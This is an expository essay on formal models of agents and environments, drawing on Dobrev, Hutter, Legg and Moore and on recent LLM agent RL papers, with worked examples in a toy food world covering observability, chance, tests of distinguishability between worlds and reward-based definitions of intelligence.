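The action can also be a whole turn, meaning everything the model writes before the world responds. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) defines actions this way and uses the interaction history as the state. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each action ends with a special end token. This token works much like the return to p₀ in Dobrev's machine, since the model produces many tokens but the world responds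 only after the last one.

| | One step is a token | One step is a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol the program emits | one token | a whole response, including any tool call |
| Symbol the program receives | nothing during a response, then a block of tokens | the tool's result or the user's next message |
| History | every token so far | the task, then all responses and replies in order |
| World | the growing text, plus the tool or user when a response ends | the tools, websites and users that reply |

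The set of possible turns is finite only if turns have a maximum length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per turn, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible turns. The number of possible pictures also has about 5,000 digits.

The two schemes fit inside each other. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a turn-level process with a token-level process inside each turn. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) accordingly uses two histories. The history hₜ contains everything up to the start of turn t, and hₜ,ᵢ also contains the tokens the model has already written in that turn. If the response aₜ consists of L tokens, its probability is

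π(aₜ | hₜ) = π(aₜ,₁ | hₜ,₁) × π(aₜ,₂ | hₜ,₂) × … × π(aₜ,L | hₜ,L).

A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. The program is the same under both descriptions, but the choice of description can affect how well it learns.

*Stratagem* (2026) gives three reasons for preferring turns to tokens. It is hard to tell which of thousands of tokens earned a reward that comes only at the end, a meaningful piece of reasoning takes more than one token, and token-level training requires more computation. Li and colleagues disagree with the third reason, at least for their own method, in which the model does the same calculations at either level.

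In the token-level scheme, some transitions add one token and others add a whole block. They argue that this mixture reduces the accuracy of the critic, a second model that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. They report that using turns gave better results on a simulated shopping site and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They tested only text environments and fairly small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, so the advantage may not hold for larger models or other kinds of environment.

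The turn is also closer to Dobrev's big step, because the world replies only when the turn ends. But a turn can contain more than the world receives. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026), each response has a reasoning section and an answer section, and only the answer contains the action. The reasoning tokens are then more like Dobrev's small steps. Two responses with the same command but different reasoning count as the same action, and the environment's reply can't depend on the reasoning.

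## The world as hidden state, response and view

Dobrev's third assumption puts the program in a world, and in 2004 Dobrev defined a world by four things:

- a set S of internal states, which can be finite or infinite
- a start state s₀
- a function World(s, a), which gives the next state when the program emits the symbol a in state s
- a function View(s), which gives the symbol the program receives in state s.

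At step i the program emits aᵢ, the world goes to the state sᵢ = World(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ), and the program receives oᵢ = View(sᵢ).

The programs P1 and P2 can run in a world with two places, left and right, where food appears only on the right. In state L, the program is on the left. In states Rf and Re, it is on the right, with food in Rf and without food in Re.

| State | Next state after "stay" | Next state after "move" | View |
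|---|---|---|---|
| L (start) | L | Rf | blank |
| Rf | Re | L | food |
| Re | Re | L | blank |

Whenever the program arrives from the left, it finds food, but the food is gone one step later. To get more, the program has to go left and come back.

### What the view hides

L and Re both show "blank". If the program moves, it gets "food" from L but another "blank" from Re. So even someone who knows the whole table can't predict the next symbol from the last one alone.

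Dobrev lets different states share a symbol, for two reasons. If every state had its own symbol, the set of states, S, would have to be finite, because the set of symbols, O, is finite. The program would also see everything in its world, which he points out people do not: "We do not see behind our back."

Two practice worlds in *AI in arbitrary world* (Dobrev, 2005) show how much difference it makes whether the program can see the whole state. A person takes the place of the program, using a panel with five lamps, three checkboxes and a button. In World 1 the lamps show the complete state. In World 2 they show one square of a noughts and crosses board, and the player has to work out the rest. The nine squares can be filled in 3⁹ = 19,683 ways, though not all of them can occur in a game. Dobrev says most people can't manage World 2. His students also failed at a noughts and crosses world in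 a 45-minute session, though he blames this partly on an encoding that made the world too complicated.

A program can make up for a restricted view by remembering. In the food world it has to remember its own outputs as well as its inputs, because "food" followed by "blank" leads to L if the program moved and to Re if it stayed. Dobrev (2019), in *Before we can find a model, we must forget about perfection*, gives the memory needed to keep track of the current state as the binary logarithm of the largest number of states that show the same symbol. Two states in the food world show "blank", so one bit is enough.

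In chess seen one square at a time, there are about 10⁴⁵ positions and 64 places to look, so Dobrev counts roughly 10⁴⁷ states. A program that already has the table could store the current state in about 156 bits. But no computer could store the table, and no program could run long enough to learn it entry by entry.

### States or histories

In Russell and Subramanian's version of this construction, World is a transition function fₑ and View is a perceptual filter fₚ. Hutter defines the environment without states, as a function q or a probability μ that depends on the whole history.

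| | Parts of the world | Source of the next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Dobrev, 2004 and 2005 | S, s₀, World, View | the view of the new state |
| Russell and Subramanian | X, X₀, fₑ, fₚ | the filter applied to the new state |
| Hutter | q or μ | all outputs and inputs so far |
| Dobrev, 2022 | S, s₀, f | the current state and the output |

In Hutter's deterministic version, q takes the outputs so far and gives the inputs so far. The only restriction is that an input can't depend on later outputs. For the food world, q gives the input "food" exactly when the program's latest output is "move" and it has moved an odd number of times, counting that move. This description doesn't use L, Rf or Re.

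We get a history from the states by starting in s₀, applying World to the outputs one after another, and recording the view of each state. The histories for all possible sequences of outputs form what Dobrev calls the tree of life. If two worlds have the same tree, the program cannot determine by any experiment which of them it is in.

The reverse translation makes every history a state. The empty history is the start state, World adds the latest output and the response to it, and View returns the last symbol. Hutter mentions this translation but finds it unnatural for his purposes, since each state then occurs at most once in a lifetime. A program could therefore never return to a state and use what it had learned there.

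We can shrink this enormous set by merging histories that have the same possible futures, as Dobrev does in his 2019 paper. In the food world, all histories with an even number of moves have the same possible futures, and so do all those with an odd number. That leaves two classes, left and right. View must also return the last symbol from the state, so the right class splits into Rf and Re, which gives the original three states.

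Dobrev's 2022 version avoids the split by merging World and View into one function f, which takes a state and an output and returns a symbol and a new state. Two states are then enough, because "food" belongs to the move from left to right rather than to a state. Rf and Re differ only in the symbol the program has just received, and everything that can happen afterwards is the same.

In 2013 Dobrev objected strongly to the history-based approach. He wrote that Legg and Hutter had replaced the world with its tree, which he compared to studying only the graphs of functions and not the functions themselves. In his view, a world has a structure that the device tries to understand, and Legg and Hutter's definition amounts to a denial that this structure exists.

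The objection is partly right, because a program needs a compact description of its world to predict it, and a list of histories isn't one. But descriptions of the food world with two, three or infinitely many states all produce the same symbols, so the program can't discover which states are real. Hutter's approach also allows hidden structure, since his Turing machine model of a computable environment has a work tape that the agent can't read.

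In 2020, Dobrev gave his best example of what a history leaves out. You walk past a pot without opening it. In one life the pot is full of gold coins, and in another it is empty. The actions and observations are identical, but Dobrev counts these as different lives because only the first offered a chance of finding gold. He therefore adds the sequence of the world's states to his description of a life. Hutter's q can also express the difference if the pots belong to two different deterministic worlds, because q specifies how each world would respond to "open". If a single world fills its pots at random, it is less clear whether q can express the difference.

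### Chance

In 2004 Dobrev thought it didn't matter whether the World function was deterministic. We live only once, so we can't go back and check whether the same action would have had the same result.

Hutter's mathematics supports him. Suppose food is present on only half of the program's arrivals on the right, at random. The world might toss a coin at each arrival, or someone might have written down all the results before the first step. For ten arrivals there are 1,024 possible lists, each with probability 1/1,024. After "food", no food and "food" on the first three arrivals, 128 lists remain, and half of them have food next. The program should expect the same thing either way. In general,

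μ(o₁…oₖ given a₁…aₖ) = the sum of μ(q) over every q that answers a₁…aₖ with o₁…oₖ.

The probability of a response is the total probability of all the deterministic worlds that would produce it. Hutter accepts interpreting μ either as real chance in the environment or as our ignorance about which deterministic environment is the true one.

Dobrev's 2005 formal definition begins with worlds that consist of independent games. If such a world is deterministic, a program can play at random until it wins once and then repeat the winning outputs forever. Dobrev found it suspicious that so simple a program could do perfectly, so he included chance explicitly by making World many-valued. A given state and output can lead to several possible next states, each with its own probability.

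Dobrev also required that any two of these possible next states have different views, so the program immediately learns the result of every chance event. He saw no sense in assuming a random change that the program could detect only later, or never.

This requirement excludes some natural descriptions. Suppose that on each step the program spends on the left, missing food on the right grows back with probability 1/2. The program receives "blank" whether or not the food grows back, so the requirement excludes this description.

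It doesn't forbid the behaviour, however. After n steps on the left, the probability of food on the right is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ. We can replace L with states L₁, L₂, L₃, …, which differ only in the number of steps taken. Moving right from L₁ leads to food with probability 1/2, from L₂ with probability 3/4, and from L₃ with probability 7/8. The chance event now happens on arrival, where the program sees the result, and every sequence of symbols is as likely as before. This requires an infinite set of states, which Dobrev's definition allows.

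His 2019 paper describes the general method, which replaces the hidden state with a belief, meaning the possible states and their probabilities given the past. Everything a state in the new model contains about the future follows from the past.

Dobrev's own examples don't always meet the 2005 requirement that the world show each random result at once. In World 2 the opponent, Tom, places his noughts at random, usually in a square the program isn't looking at. The pot of gold is a harder case. If the world fills pots at random, the requirement means that an unopened pot has no contents, and the two lives from the 2020 paper are the same. Dobrev therefore can't keep both the requirement and the difference between those lives.

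In 2020 he also divided each step into two half-steps, or plies, an idea he took from Boutilier, Reiter and Price. The program's output leads to an intermediate state, and then "nature" chooses a symbol, which leads to the next state. The transition is deterministic once both choices are known.

The 2022 version gives f a third argument, the throw of a die. The die has k faces, which needn't be equally likely, and k also measures the complexity of the world. Different faces can produce the same symbol but different new states, so hidden chance events are possible again.

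To explain a life so far, Dobrev looks for a function f and a sequence of throws that together would have produced that life. He sets the probability of each face to its relative frequency in the sequence. If a two-faced die shows its first face three times and its second face once, the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. That exact sequence then has a probability of 27/256, or about 0.105, compared with 0.0625 for a fair die.

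The die lets a program describe a random world without listing the results. A deterministic description can produce the same symbols, but it has to contain the results so far or a rule that happens to generate them. Dobrev notes that such a rule will fail a few steps later and the search has to start again, whereas a description with a die remains valid. He therefore expects a program that uses dice to be far more efficient.

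### Other agents in the world

*The Definition of AI in Terms of Multi Agent Systems* (Dobrev, 2012) considers worlds with n agents. The function World then takes the current state and a list of actions, one from each agent, and each agent can have its own view. A die is like an extra agent that moves at random.

Dobrev proves that every world with several agents has an equivalent world with a single agent. Each of the other agents follows some strategy, even if only a stupid or random one, so some function describes its behaviour. If we build these functions into World, the program's own output is the only action left as an argument. The new state also has to include whatever the other agents remember.

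A program playing noughts and crosses can treat its opponent as part of the environment, in which a nought appears after each cross unless the game is over. This description is correct, but a program using it would have difficulty predicting where the next nought will appear. It is simpler to suppose that an opponent places the noughts and wants to win. Dobrev recommends treating something as an agent when its behaviour is complicated and hard to predict, and sees little point in doing so for a vacuum cleaner.

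With several agents, the order of moves matters. Dobrev imagines two agents who each choose 0 or 1, in a world that becomes "even" if the sum is even and "odd" otherwise. Neither can guarantee an even world if they choose at the same time, but an agent that sees the other's choice before making its own always can.

In the 2022 version, moves come in a fixed order. The program moves first and the others follow, each knowing the world's full state and all earlier moves in that step. Some are friends, some are foes and some play at random. Dobrev assumes they are clever enough to work out which move is best for the program and which is worst.

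A program that mistakes chance for an opponent will be too cautious. In Dobrev's 2005 example, a commuter walks to the car park and takes the bus only if the car has been stolen. A commuter who always assumed the worst would go straight to the bus stop.

### A Turing machine as the world

For his test worlds, Dobrev needs programs that calculate World and View. In 2005 he uses nearly the same Turing machine as for the AI, but with the roles reversed, so it reads symbols from A and writes symbols from O. This machine is also in state p₀ at every exchange, so the state of the world is on the tape. Besides the symbols in A and O, it can use only λ, the empty cell.

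The food world can run on a machine with five states and three cells of tape. At each exchange the head is on the third cell, which contains the program's output. The machine writes its reply in the second cell. The first cell marks the program's position. It is empty while the program is on the left and contains the symbol "move" while the program is on the right.

| State | Reads | Writes | Head goes | Next state |
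|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | stay | stay | left | b |
| p₀ | move | move | left | m₁ |
| m₁ | anything | the same symbol | left | m₂ |
| m₂ | λ | move | right | f |
| m₂ | move | λ | right | b |
| f | anything | food | right | p₀ |
| b | anything | blank | right | p₀ |

If the program stays, the machine replies "blank" after two small steps. If it moves, the machine goes to the first cell, changes the marker, and replies after four small steps. Dobrev requires an instruction for every combination of state and symbol, but the combinations omitted here never occur, so their instructions can be anything.

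Chance can enter only in the small step that ends a big step. In that step, the table may contain several equally likely instructions for the same situation, as long as each writes a different symbol. This is how Dobrev builds in his requirement that chance events be visible. For example, if we add a second instruction for state f that writes "blank", food will be present on half of the arrivals.

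Two rules ensure that the program always gets a reply and that every game ends. The first is a limit of 800 small steps, after which the interrupted instruction writes "draw" and returns the machine to p₀. This can change the world as well as end the game, because "draw" replaces whatever the instruction would have written on the tape.

Under the second rule, if 1,000 big steps pass without a victory, loss or draw, the next reply is "draw". The food machine never writes any of these three symbols, so all its games in Dobrev's test would end this way. Dobrev considered wiping the tape after each game, which would make the games independent, but decided that some connection between them was better. A program that is on the right when one game ends therefore starts the next game there too.

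The limit in the 2022 paper applies to the models that a program builds of its world. A model with k machine states may take up to 1,000 × k small steps to calculate each response. If it takes longer, it returns the symbol "finish", which isn't in O and is never sent to the program by the world. "Finish" means that the model can't predict anything beyond that point, though the program's life continues.

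## How a program and a world produce a life

A program has a rule for its outputs and a world has a rule for its replies, but they produce symbols only once someone connects them. Hutter connects them by letting two Turing machines share their tapes.

### Two machines, four tapes

Each of Hutter's machines reads from an input tape and writes on an output tape, and its heads move along both in one direction only. It also has a work tape, on which the head can move back and forth. The program and the world each have a private work tape, but they share the other two tapes. The program's output tape is the world's input tape, and the world's output tape is the program's input tape.

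Neither machine can access the other's work tape, so, unlike in Dobrev's construction, the world's reply can't overwrite the program's memory. This separation is doubtful when the program is physically part of its world.

On each shared tape, the reading head must stay to the left of the writing head, so a machine can read only what the other has already written. At the start, every head is at the beginning of its tape and the work tapes are empty. The program writes first, and the two machines then take turns. Hutter calls machines that behave this way chronological Turing machines.

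### One pair, one history

Suppose that both machines are deterministic. Let p be the function that the program carries out and q the one that the world carries out. Then

a₁…aₖ = p(o₁…oₖ₋₁)

o₁…oₖ = q(a₁…aₖ).

Each output depends only on symbols already exchanged, so these equations are not circular, even though the program and the world take each other's outputs as inputs. The program produces its first output before reading anything, so p alone determines a₁. The world then reads a₁, and q determines o₁. The program reads o₁, which determines a₂, and so on. A deterministic program and a deterministic world therefore produce exactly one history. If either machine hangs, the history stops at that point.

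Here are the first six steps of P1 and P2 in the food world, starting in state L:

| Step | P1 emits | New state | P1 receives | P2 emits | New state | P2 receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | move | Rf | food | move | Rf | food |
| 2 | move | L | blank | stay | Re | blank |
| 3 | move | Rf | food | move | L | blank |
| 4 | move | L | blank | move | Rf | food |
| 5 | move | Rf | food | stay | Re | blank |
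| 6 | move | L | blank | move | L | blank |

P1 receives food at steps 1, 3 and 5, and P2 only at steps 1 and 4. P2 loses a step each time by staying on the right after the food has gone. P2 would do better than P1 in a world where the food on the right never ran out, because it would receive food every step, while P1 would still receive it every second step.

### Why finite machines repeat themselves

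Both lives in the table are cycles, P1's two steps long and P2's three. If a program and its environment are both deterministic and have finitely many states, the life they produce must end up in a cycle.

If a program has p states and its world has w, the pair returns to an earlier joint state within p × w steps. A joint state is the program's state together with the world's state, and it determines the next output, the reply and the next joint state. There are p × w possible joint states, so a list of the joint states before each step from 1 to p × w + 1 must contain the same one twice. From the second occurrence onwards, the pair repeats everything it did after the first.

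P2 has two states and the food world has three, so their joint state must recur within six steps. It recurs after three, going from (M, L) to (S, Rf) to (M, Re) and back to (M, L). Some pairs need the full p × w steps. For example, if a program alternates between two states and a world cycles through three, both regardless of what they receive, the joint state first recurs after six steps.

The limit grows quickly with memory. A program with 20 bits of memory and a world with 30 bits have 2⁵⁰ joint states, or about 10¹⁵. At one step per second, the pair could run for about 36 million years before it had to repeat.

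If a program has an endless tape, its life may never become a cycle, even though the food world has only three states. For example, the program could wait on the left for one step after its first visit to the right, two steps after its second visit, and so on.

### Exchanging program and world

In 2000, Hutter noted a "nice symmetry" between the agent and its environment, which P2 illustrates. P2 has a set of states, a starting state, a rule for the next state and an output for each state, which are the four parts of a world in Dobrev's definition. We could therefore call P2 the world and the food world the program without changing the tables.

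The remaining difference between the program and the world is that the program goes first. Its k-th output can depend on k − 1 inputs, while the world's k-th reply can depend on k outputs. A reward would break the symmetry more, but the three assumptions don't include one.

### Birth, life and the two trees

Dobrev uses "birth" for the moment when the program starts, and s₀ is the state of the world at that moment. He draws a tree of the states that the program can reach, with s₀ as the root. Every node has one branch for each symbol in A, and each branch leads to the state that follows when the program outputs that symbol. The program's life is the path from the root to the present moment.

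If we replace every state in this tree with its view, we get the tree of life. In the food world, the two trees begin like this:

| Outputs since birth | Tree of states | Tree of life |
|---|---|---|
| none | L | blank |
| stay | L | blank |
| move | Rf | food |
| stay, stay | L | blank |
| stay, move | Rf | food |
| move, stay | Re | blank |
| move, move | L | blank |

The same state can occur at many nodes. The sixth level has 64 nodes, but there are only three states. P1's life and P2's life are two of the 64 paths to that level. They share their first branch and separate at the second.

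In 2022 Dobrev used a larger tree, the tree of all possibilities, which belongs to no particular world. It branches at every output and again at every input, and a life is any path in it that starts from the root. With two outputs and two inputs, it contains 4⁶ = 4,096 different histories of six steps. (Dobrev's tree also has branches for the symbol "finish", which the count leaves out.)

P2's policy is compatible with 64 of these histories, one for every possible sequence of inputs. The food world is also compatible with 64, one for every possible sequence of outputs. Only one history is compatible with both, and it is P2's life in the food world. If the program or the world involves chance, more than one history may be compatible with both.

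### Worlds that no experiment can tell apart

We can now prove Dobrev's claim that no experiment distinguishes two worlds with the same tree of life. An experiment here is a rule for choosing outputs, possibly in response to earlier inputs, together with a rule for drawing a conclusion from the resulting history. The proof goes step by step:

- Before step 1, the history is empty in both worlds.
- Suppose that the histories are the same after k steps. The program then emits the same next output in both worlds, because its output depends only on the history.
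- The outputs since birth are now the same in both worlds, so they lead to the same place in both trees. The symbols there are the same, so the program receives the same input, and the histories are the same after k + 1 steps.

The program must therefore draw the same conclusion in both worlds. Tossing coins doesn't help, because the same tosses lead to the same history in both.

It is easy to construct such a pair of worlds. Here is the food world with two copies of state L:

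| State | Next state after "stay" | Next state after "move" | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ (start) | L₂ | Rf | blank |
| L₂ | L₁ | Rf | blank |
| Rf | Re | L₂ | food |
| Re | Re | L₁ | blank |

If we erase the small numbers, this becomes the original table with one row written twice. Every sequence of outputs therefore leads to the same symbols as before, so no program can determine whether its world has three states or four.

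Because program and world play symmetric roles, no world can distinguish two programs that carry out the same policy, if only their outputs count and not the time they take. P1 and its slow twin, which calculates digits of π, are two such programs.

When the trees of two worlds differ, some finite sequence of outputs leads to different symbols, so some program has a different life in each world. But a particular program may never output that sequence. For example, P1 has the same life in the food world as in the world where the food never runs out, because it never stays on the right. P2 gets different inputs in these two worlds at step 2.

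### Moore's experiments

L and Re also show the same symbol, but they aren't copies of each other, because the program can tell them apart by moving once. It can't do so by staying, however many times it stays.

In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore studied experiments on machines with finitely many states. He called them "gedanken-experiments", borrowing the physicists' word for thought experiments. As Calude, Calude and Khoussainov describe in *Deterministic Automata* (1996), an experimenter feeds a finite sequence of symbols into such a machine, observes the symbols that come out, and tries to work out which state the machine started in.

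To find out which states an experiment can separate, we first group states with the same view. We then split a group whenever some output leads two of its members into different groups, and repeat until no group splits. In the version with two copies of L, the first groups are {L₁, L₂, Re} and {Rf}. "Move" leads from L₁ and L₂ to Rf but from Re to L₁, so Re gets its own group. L₁ and L₂ stay together because each output leads both to the same group.

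Each useful round of splitting adds at least one group. Splitting can only happen if there are at least two groups to start with, and a world with n states can have at most n groups, so there are at most n − 2 useful rounds. So if an experiment can separate two states at all, n − 2 outputs are enough. The three-state food world needs only one output.

We can use the same method to compare two finite worlds by treating their tables as one large table. If the worlds have m and n states and their trees of life agree for the first m + n − 2 levels below the root, the trees agree at every level.

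Calude and colleagues prove that merging the states that no experiment can tell apart produces the smallest machine with the same responses. Any other machine of that size with the same responses differs from it only in the names of its states. For the world with L₁ and L₂, the smallest machine is the original food world. The structure that a program could in principle discover is therefore definite, even though infinitely many larger worlds would look the same.

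Moore's experiments also led to a less encouraging result, which Calude and colleagues summarise as the impossibility of determining the initial state of an automaton. This is true of some machines, and this world is one of them:

| State | Next state after "stay" | Next state after "move" | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Z | Y | blank |
| X | W | Y | blank |
| Y | Z | Z | blank |
| Z | Z | Z | food |

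Suppose the program knows this table but not the starting state, and the world starts in W. If the program stays, it receives "food", as it would have from Y. Staying leads to Z from both states, so no later output can reveal which one the world started in. If the program moves instead, it receives "blank", as it would have from X, and moving leads to Y from both states. Whichever output the program tries first, it can no longer get the evidence that the other would have given.

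Someone with two copies of the machine, both in W, could stay in one and move in the other. The first result excludes X and the second excludes Y, which leaves W, but a program with one life can't do this. Some researchers have suggested such machines as a discrete model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, where one measurement can rule out another.

But the result doesn't hold for every machine. In the food world, one look and one move always reveal the starting state. Calude and colleagues give an example with three states and the symbols a and b where a single experiment is also enough, because the sequence aab produces a different response (0011, 0100 or 1000) for each starting state.

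### Living only once

Dobrev's claim that it doesn't matter whether the world is deterministic also depends on the program having only one life. The program can return to the left side of the food world and move again, but this doesn't repeat the experiment exactly, because the world might be in L₁ on one visit and L₂ on the next.

Since a prepared list can produce the same symbols as coin tosses, any finite life has a deterministic explanation. Dobrev thinks it is better to ask whether there is a rule behind the World function. His example is a computer's pseudo-random numbers. A rule generates them, but it is so hard to find that we can treat the numbers as random.

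The claim is right as long as the world may have any number of states. If that number is limited, the claim can fail, because a deterministic program and world with finitely many states must eventually repeat themselves. For example, P1 might be in a version of the food world where food is present on half of its arrivals, at random. If a deterministic world with at most 100 states produced P1's inputs, they would have to enter a cycle of at most 100 steps by step 100. Over 1,000 steps, random arrivals have less than one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing such a pattern. Someone who knew the limit could therefore conclude from a single life that the world wasn't deterministic.

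The claim also fails if the program can start again, as it can in Dobrev's 2005 worlds of independent games. Each new game is like a new birth, so the program can repeat its outputs and compare the results.

An outside tester needs only one run to see everything a deterministic program and environment do up to a given step. If chance is involved, a second run may turn out differently, so the tester needs many runs to find out how well the program usually does.

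### Who goes first

Hutter's program writes an output before it reads any input, and a life in Dobrev's 2022 paper also begins with an output. Russell and Subramanian's agent receives a percept first. Dobrev's 2004 paper numbers both inputs and outputs from zero and includes the view of s₀, so the program's first input doesn't depend on anything the program has done.

Either order of input and output is easy to convert into the other. If a world normally starts with an input, we can put the output first by having the world ignore the program's first output and reply with the view of its starting state. The program then has to emit one filler symbol before it receives its first input.

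We can't let the program and the world both respond instantly to each other. Suppose the world is in L and P2's rule applies to the current input instead of the previous one. The program must then move if it is receiving "blank" and stay if it is receiving "food". But in L, moving produces "food" and staying produces "blank", so no pair of symbols satisfies both rules.

The opposite rule, to move on "food" and stay on "blank", has two solutions, "move" with "food" and "stay" with "blank", and nothing determines which one happens. To guarantee exactly one history, at least one side's symbol must not depend on the other's current symbol. In the food world, the program meets this condition because its output depends only on its state.

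Both sides can choose in this way. In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers replace Hutter's two Turing machines with two Moore machines, which are finite-state machines whose output depends only on their current state. P1, P2 and the food world are all Moore machines. In Hutter's scheme, one machine effectively stops while the other calculates, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues' machines both emit a symbol at the same time, and each reads the other's symbol one step later.

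This changes P2's life:

| Step | P2 emits | World's state | World emits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | move | L | blank |
| 2 | move | Rf | food |
| 3 | stay | L | blank |
| 4 | move | L | blank |
| 5 | move | Rf | food |
| 6 | stay | L | blank |

The program still stays after it receives "food", but its previous "move" has already taken it back to the left, so it wastes a step there instead of on the right. The difference comes entirely from the timing of the exchange, because neither machine's table has changed.

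Hutter's machines take turns, but they can also represent simultaneous moves. Hutter does this by withholding the program's output aₖ from the environment until the program has received its input oₖ. The probability of oₖ may then depend on everything up to oₖ₋₁ but not on aₖ. The environment can use aₖ from the next cycle onwards.

In rock, paper, scissors, for example, with ordinary turns the world reads the program's "rock" before it replies, so it could always answer "paper". Under Hutter's restriction, it has to choose without seeing the program's move. The symbol for who won can't come until the next cycle, because it depends on both choices and oₖ can't depend on aₖ.

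Hutter also points out that his agent and the environment already move simultaneously if we count a whole policy as a single move. The policy p contains the program's response to every possible input, and the function q contains the world's response to every possible output. Both can be fixed at the same time, and together they determine the entire life. He adds that the comparison with game theory ends there, because the environment isn't a second player trying to get the best result for itself.

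## What must be added to define intelligence

To define intelligence, we need to add a way to rank lives and a set of worlds, each with a weight. P1 gets more food than P2 in the food world, where food appears only when the program arrives from the left, but this doesn't make P1 more intelligent. The three assumptions don't make "food" better than "blank", and P2 gets more food than P1 in the world where the food never runs out.

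### Which life is better

In *One talk about the Artificial Intelligence*, Dobrev compares the lives of a patient in a vegetative state, a university professor and a mafia godfather. Suppose that seeing a Swiss resort is good and working in a coal mine is bad. The patient then has the best life, because the hospital is in a Swiss resort, and the godfather has the worst, because he ends up in prison, working in a coal mine. Ranking the lives by money instead reverses the order.

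For a program, some input symbols are good and others are bad. In the 2005 version, life is a series of games, victory is good, loss is bad, and a draw is both. The success of a life is

(2 × victories + draws) / (2 × games).

A program with 50 victories, 20 draws and 30 losses has a success of 120/200, or 0.6. Dobrev rejected the simpler formula of victories minus losses because the result could grow without limit in an endless life.

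The proportion stays between 0 and 1, but it might never settle. Dobrev imagines a world that gives one victory, then two losses, four victories, eight losses and so on, so the proportion keeps swinging between about 2/3 and 1/3. In such cases he takes the midpoint of the two limits, which is 1/2 here.

The 2022 version scores single symbols instead of games. The symbol "good" is worth 1, "bad" is worth −1 and every other symbol 0, and success is the average reward per step. If "food" is the good symbol, P1's success in the food world is 1/2 in the long run and P2's is 1/3. No program can do better than 1/2, because it needs a step to go back to the left after each meal.

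A finite beginning doesn't affect a long-run average, so a program that stays on the left for a million steps and then copies P1 also has a success of 1/2. Dobrev therefore grades a life with a sequence of numbers, which starts with its success and continues with the reward at each step. P1's grade is 1/2, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and the other program's is 1/2, 0, 0, 0, 0, …. The better grade is the one with the larger number at the first place where they differ, so P1's is better because its second number is 1 rather than 0.

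### Reward inside the input

Hutter's credit, which is part of the input, serves the same purpose as Dobrev's good and bad symbols. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) explain why they use a reward to set the agent's goal. If the programmer built the goal into the agent, each agent could have only one goal. If the tester explained the goal in words, the agent would need language, which is too much to require even of a dog. A reward needs no explanation. For example, the environment can send (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0) or (hot, 0.3), where the number is the reward. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, but it must learn what earns reward in each environment.

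Adding a reward makes the relationship between program and world asymmetric. The food world's symbols now include a score for P2, but P2 sends no score back. Dobrev describes the difference by saying that only the device has an objective.

The reward has to come from outside the program. As Dobrev reports, Legg and Hutter pointed out that students who marked their own exams would all get excellent results. Humans fit this scheme badly. Dobrev regards pain and pleasure as instincts that often mislead, for example at the dentist. In his view, evolution determines whether a human life succeeds, and the person never receives the result.

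### Programs that satisfy the definition too easily

In 2005, Dobrev tested his definition against six programs that he called "trivial decisions", TD1 to TD6. Several satisfied a version of the definition but were not what he was looking for, so he changed it.

Dobrev began with endless lives made up of independent, deterministic games. The program TD1 plays at random until its first victory, then repeats the winning outputs. If victory is impossible, it keeps playing at random, even if it could draw every game. TD2 corrects this by trying every strategy for a single game in turn. It repeats the first victory it finds or, if there is none, the last draw. A game has at most 1,000 steps, so the number of strategies is finite. Dobrev added chance to the worlds because TD2 achieves the best possible long-run success in every world of this deterministic kind.

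A program then has to compare expected results. Dobrev's Max-Sum algorithm works backwards from the end of the game, where a victory is worth 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0. At each of the world's moves, it averages the values of the possible replies, weighted by their probabilities. At each of the program's moves, it takes the highest value. Suppose "move" leads to victory with probability 0.6 and otherwise to a loss, while "stay" always leads to a draw. The values are 0.6 and 0.5, so the program chooses "move". A chess program would choose "stay", because it values each move by the worst possible reply.

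TD3 plays at random until it has enough statistics to estimate all the probabilities, then uses Max-Sum. Nobody can write TD3, because nobody can say when the statistics are sufficient. TD4 plans with whatever statistics it has and occasionally experiments. Experimenting less often brings its long-run success closer to the best possible, but makes it learn more slowly. Dobrev calls the gap between its long-run success and the best possible "courage", and concludes that a more cowardly program is closer to perfection if life is endless.

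TD4 satisfies the definition with chance included, but it could take longer than any real lifetime to learn. Suppose a program can win a game only by producing one particular sequence of 20 outputs, with two possible outputs at each step. There are about a million sequences, so a program without clues will probably need hundreds of thousands of games to win once, a delay that makes no difference in an endless life.

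Dobrev therefore limited life to 100 games of at most 1,000 steps each. (He gives the maximum length of a life as 10,000 steps, but 100 times 1,000 is 100,000.) In 100 games, the program has about one chance in 10,000 of finding the winning sequence.

With finite lives and a finite set of test worlds, some strategy has the highest average success. TD5 finds it by comparing all strategies in all the worlds before its first move. Dobrev thought accepting only the best program was too restrictive, and considered accepting any program within 10% of TD5's average. But nobody can calculate that average in practice, so nobody could check whether a program qualified. He chose a fixed pass mark of 70% instead.

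TD6 is closer to his idea of AI because it builds a model of the world. It tries deterministic Turing machines, starting with the shortest, until it finds one that would have produced its life so far. It then uses this machine to plan a few steps ahead, as chess programs do.

TD6 shows what is wrong with searching for a whole world at once, but it doesn't lead to another change in the definition, which ignores efficiency. An earlier program of Dobrev's searched for Turing machines that generate a given sequence, and the search became unmanageable for machines larger than size five. He concluded that a model should have many parts that the program can change separately, like the axioms of a theory.

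### Mistakes that can't be repaired

Suppose we add a third output, "jump", to the food world. It takes the program into a pit that it can never leave and where it receives only "blank". A program that has no prior information about this world can find out what "jump" does only by trying it. A program that never tries it does well, but through luck or timidity, which have little to do with intelligence. Dobrev's 2004 definition excludes such worlds.

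In another example from Legg and Hutter, someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player gets the note for each "yes" and nothing for a "no". An intelligent player will be saying "yes" every time by the thirteenth note, but a "yes" to that note gets the player shot. A very unintelligent player might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing the actions most likely to succeed on the available evidence, even if they sometimes fail.

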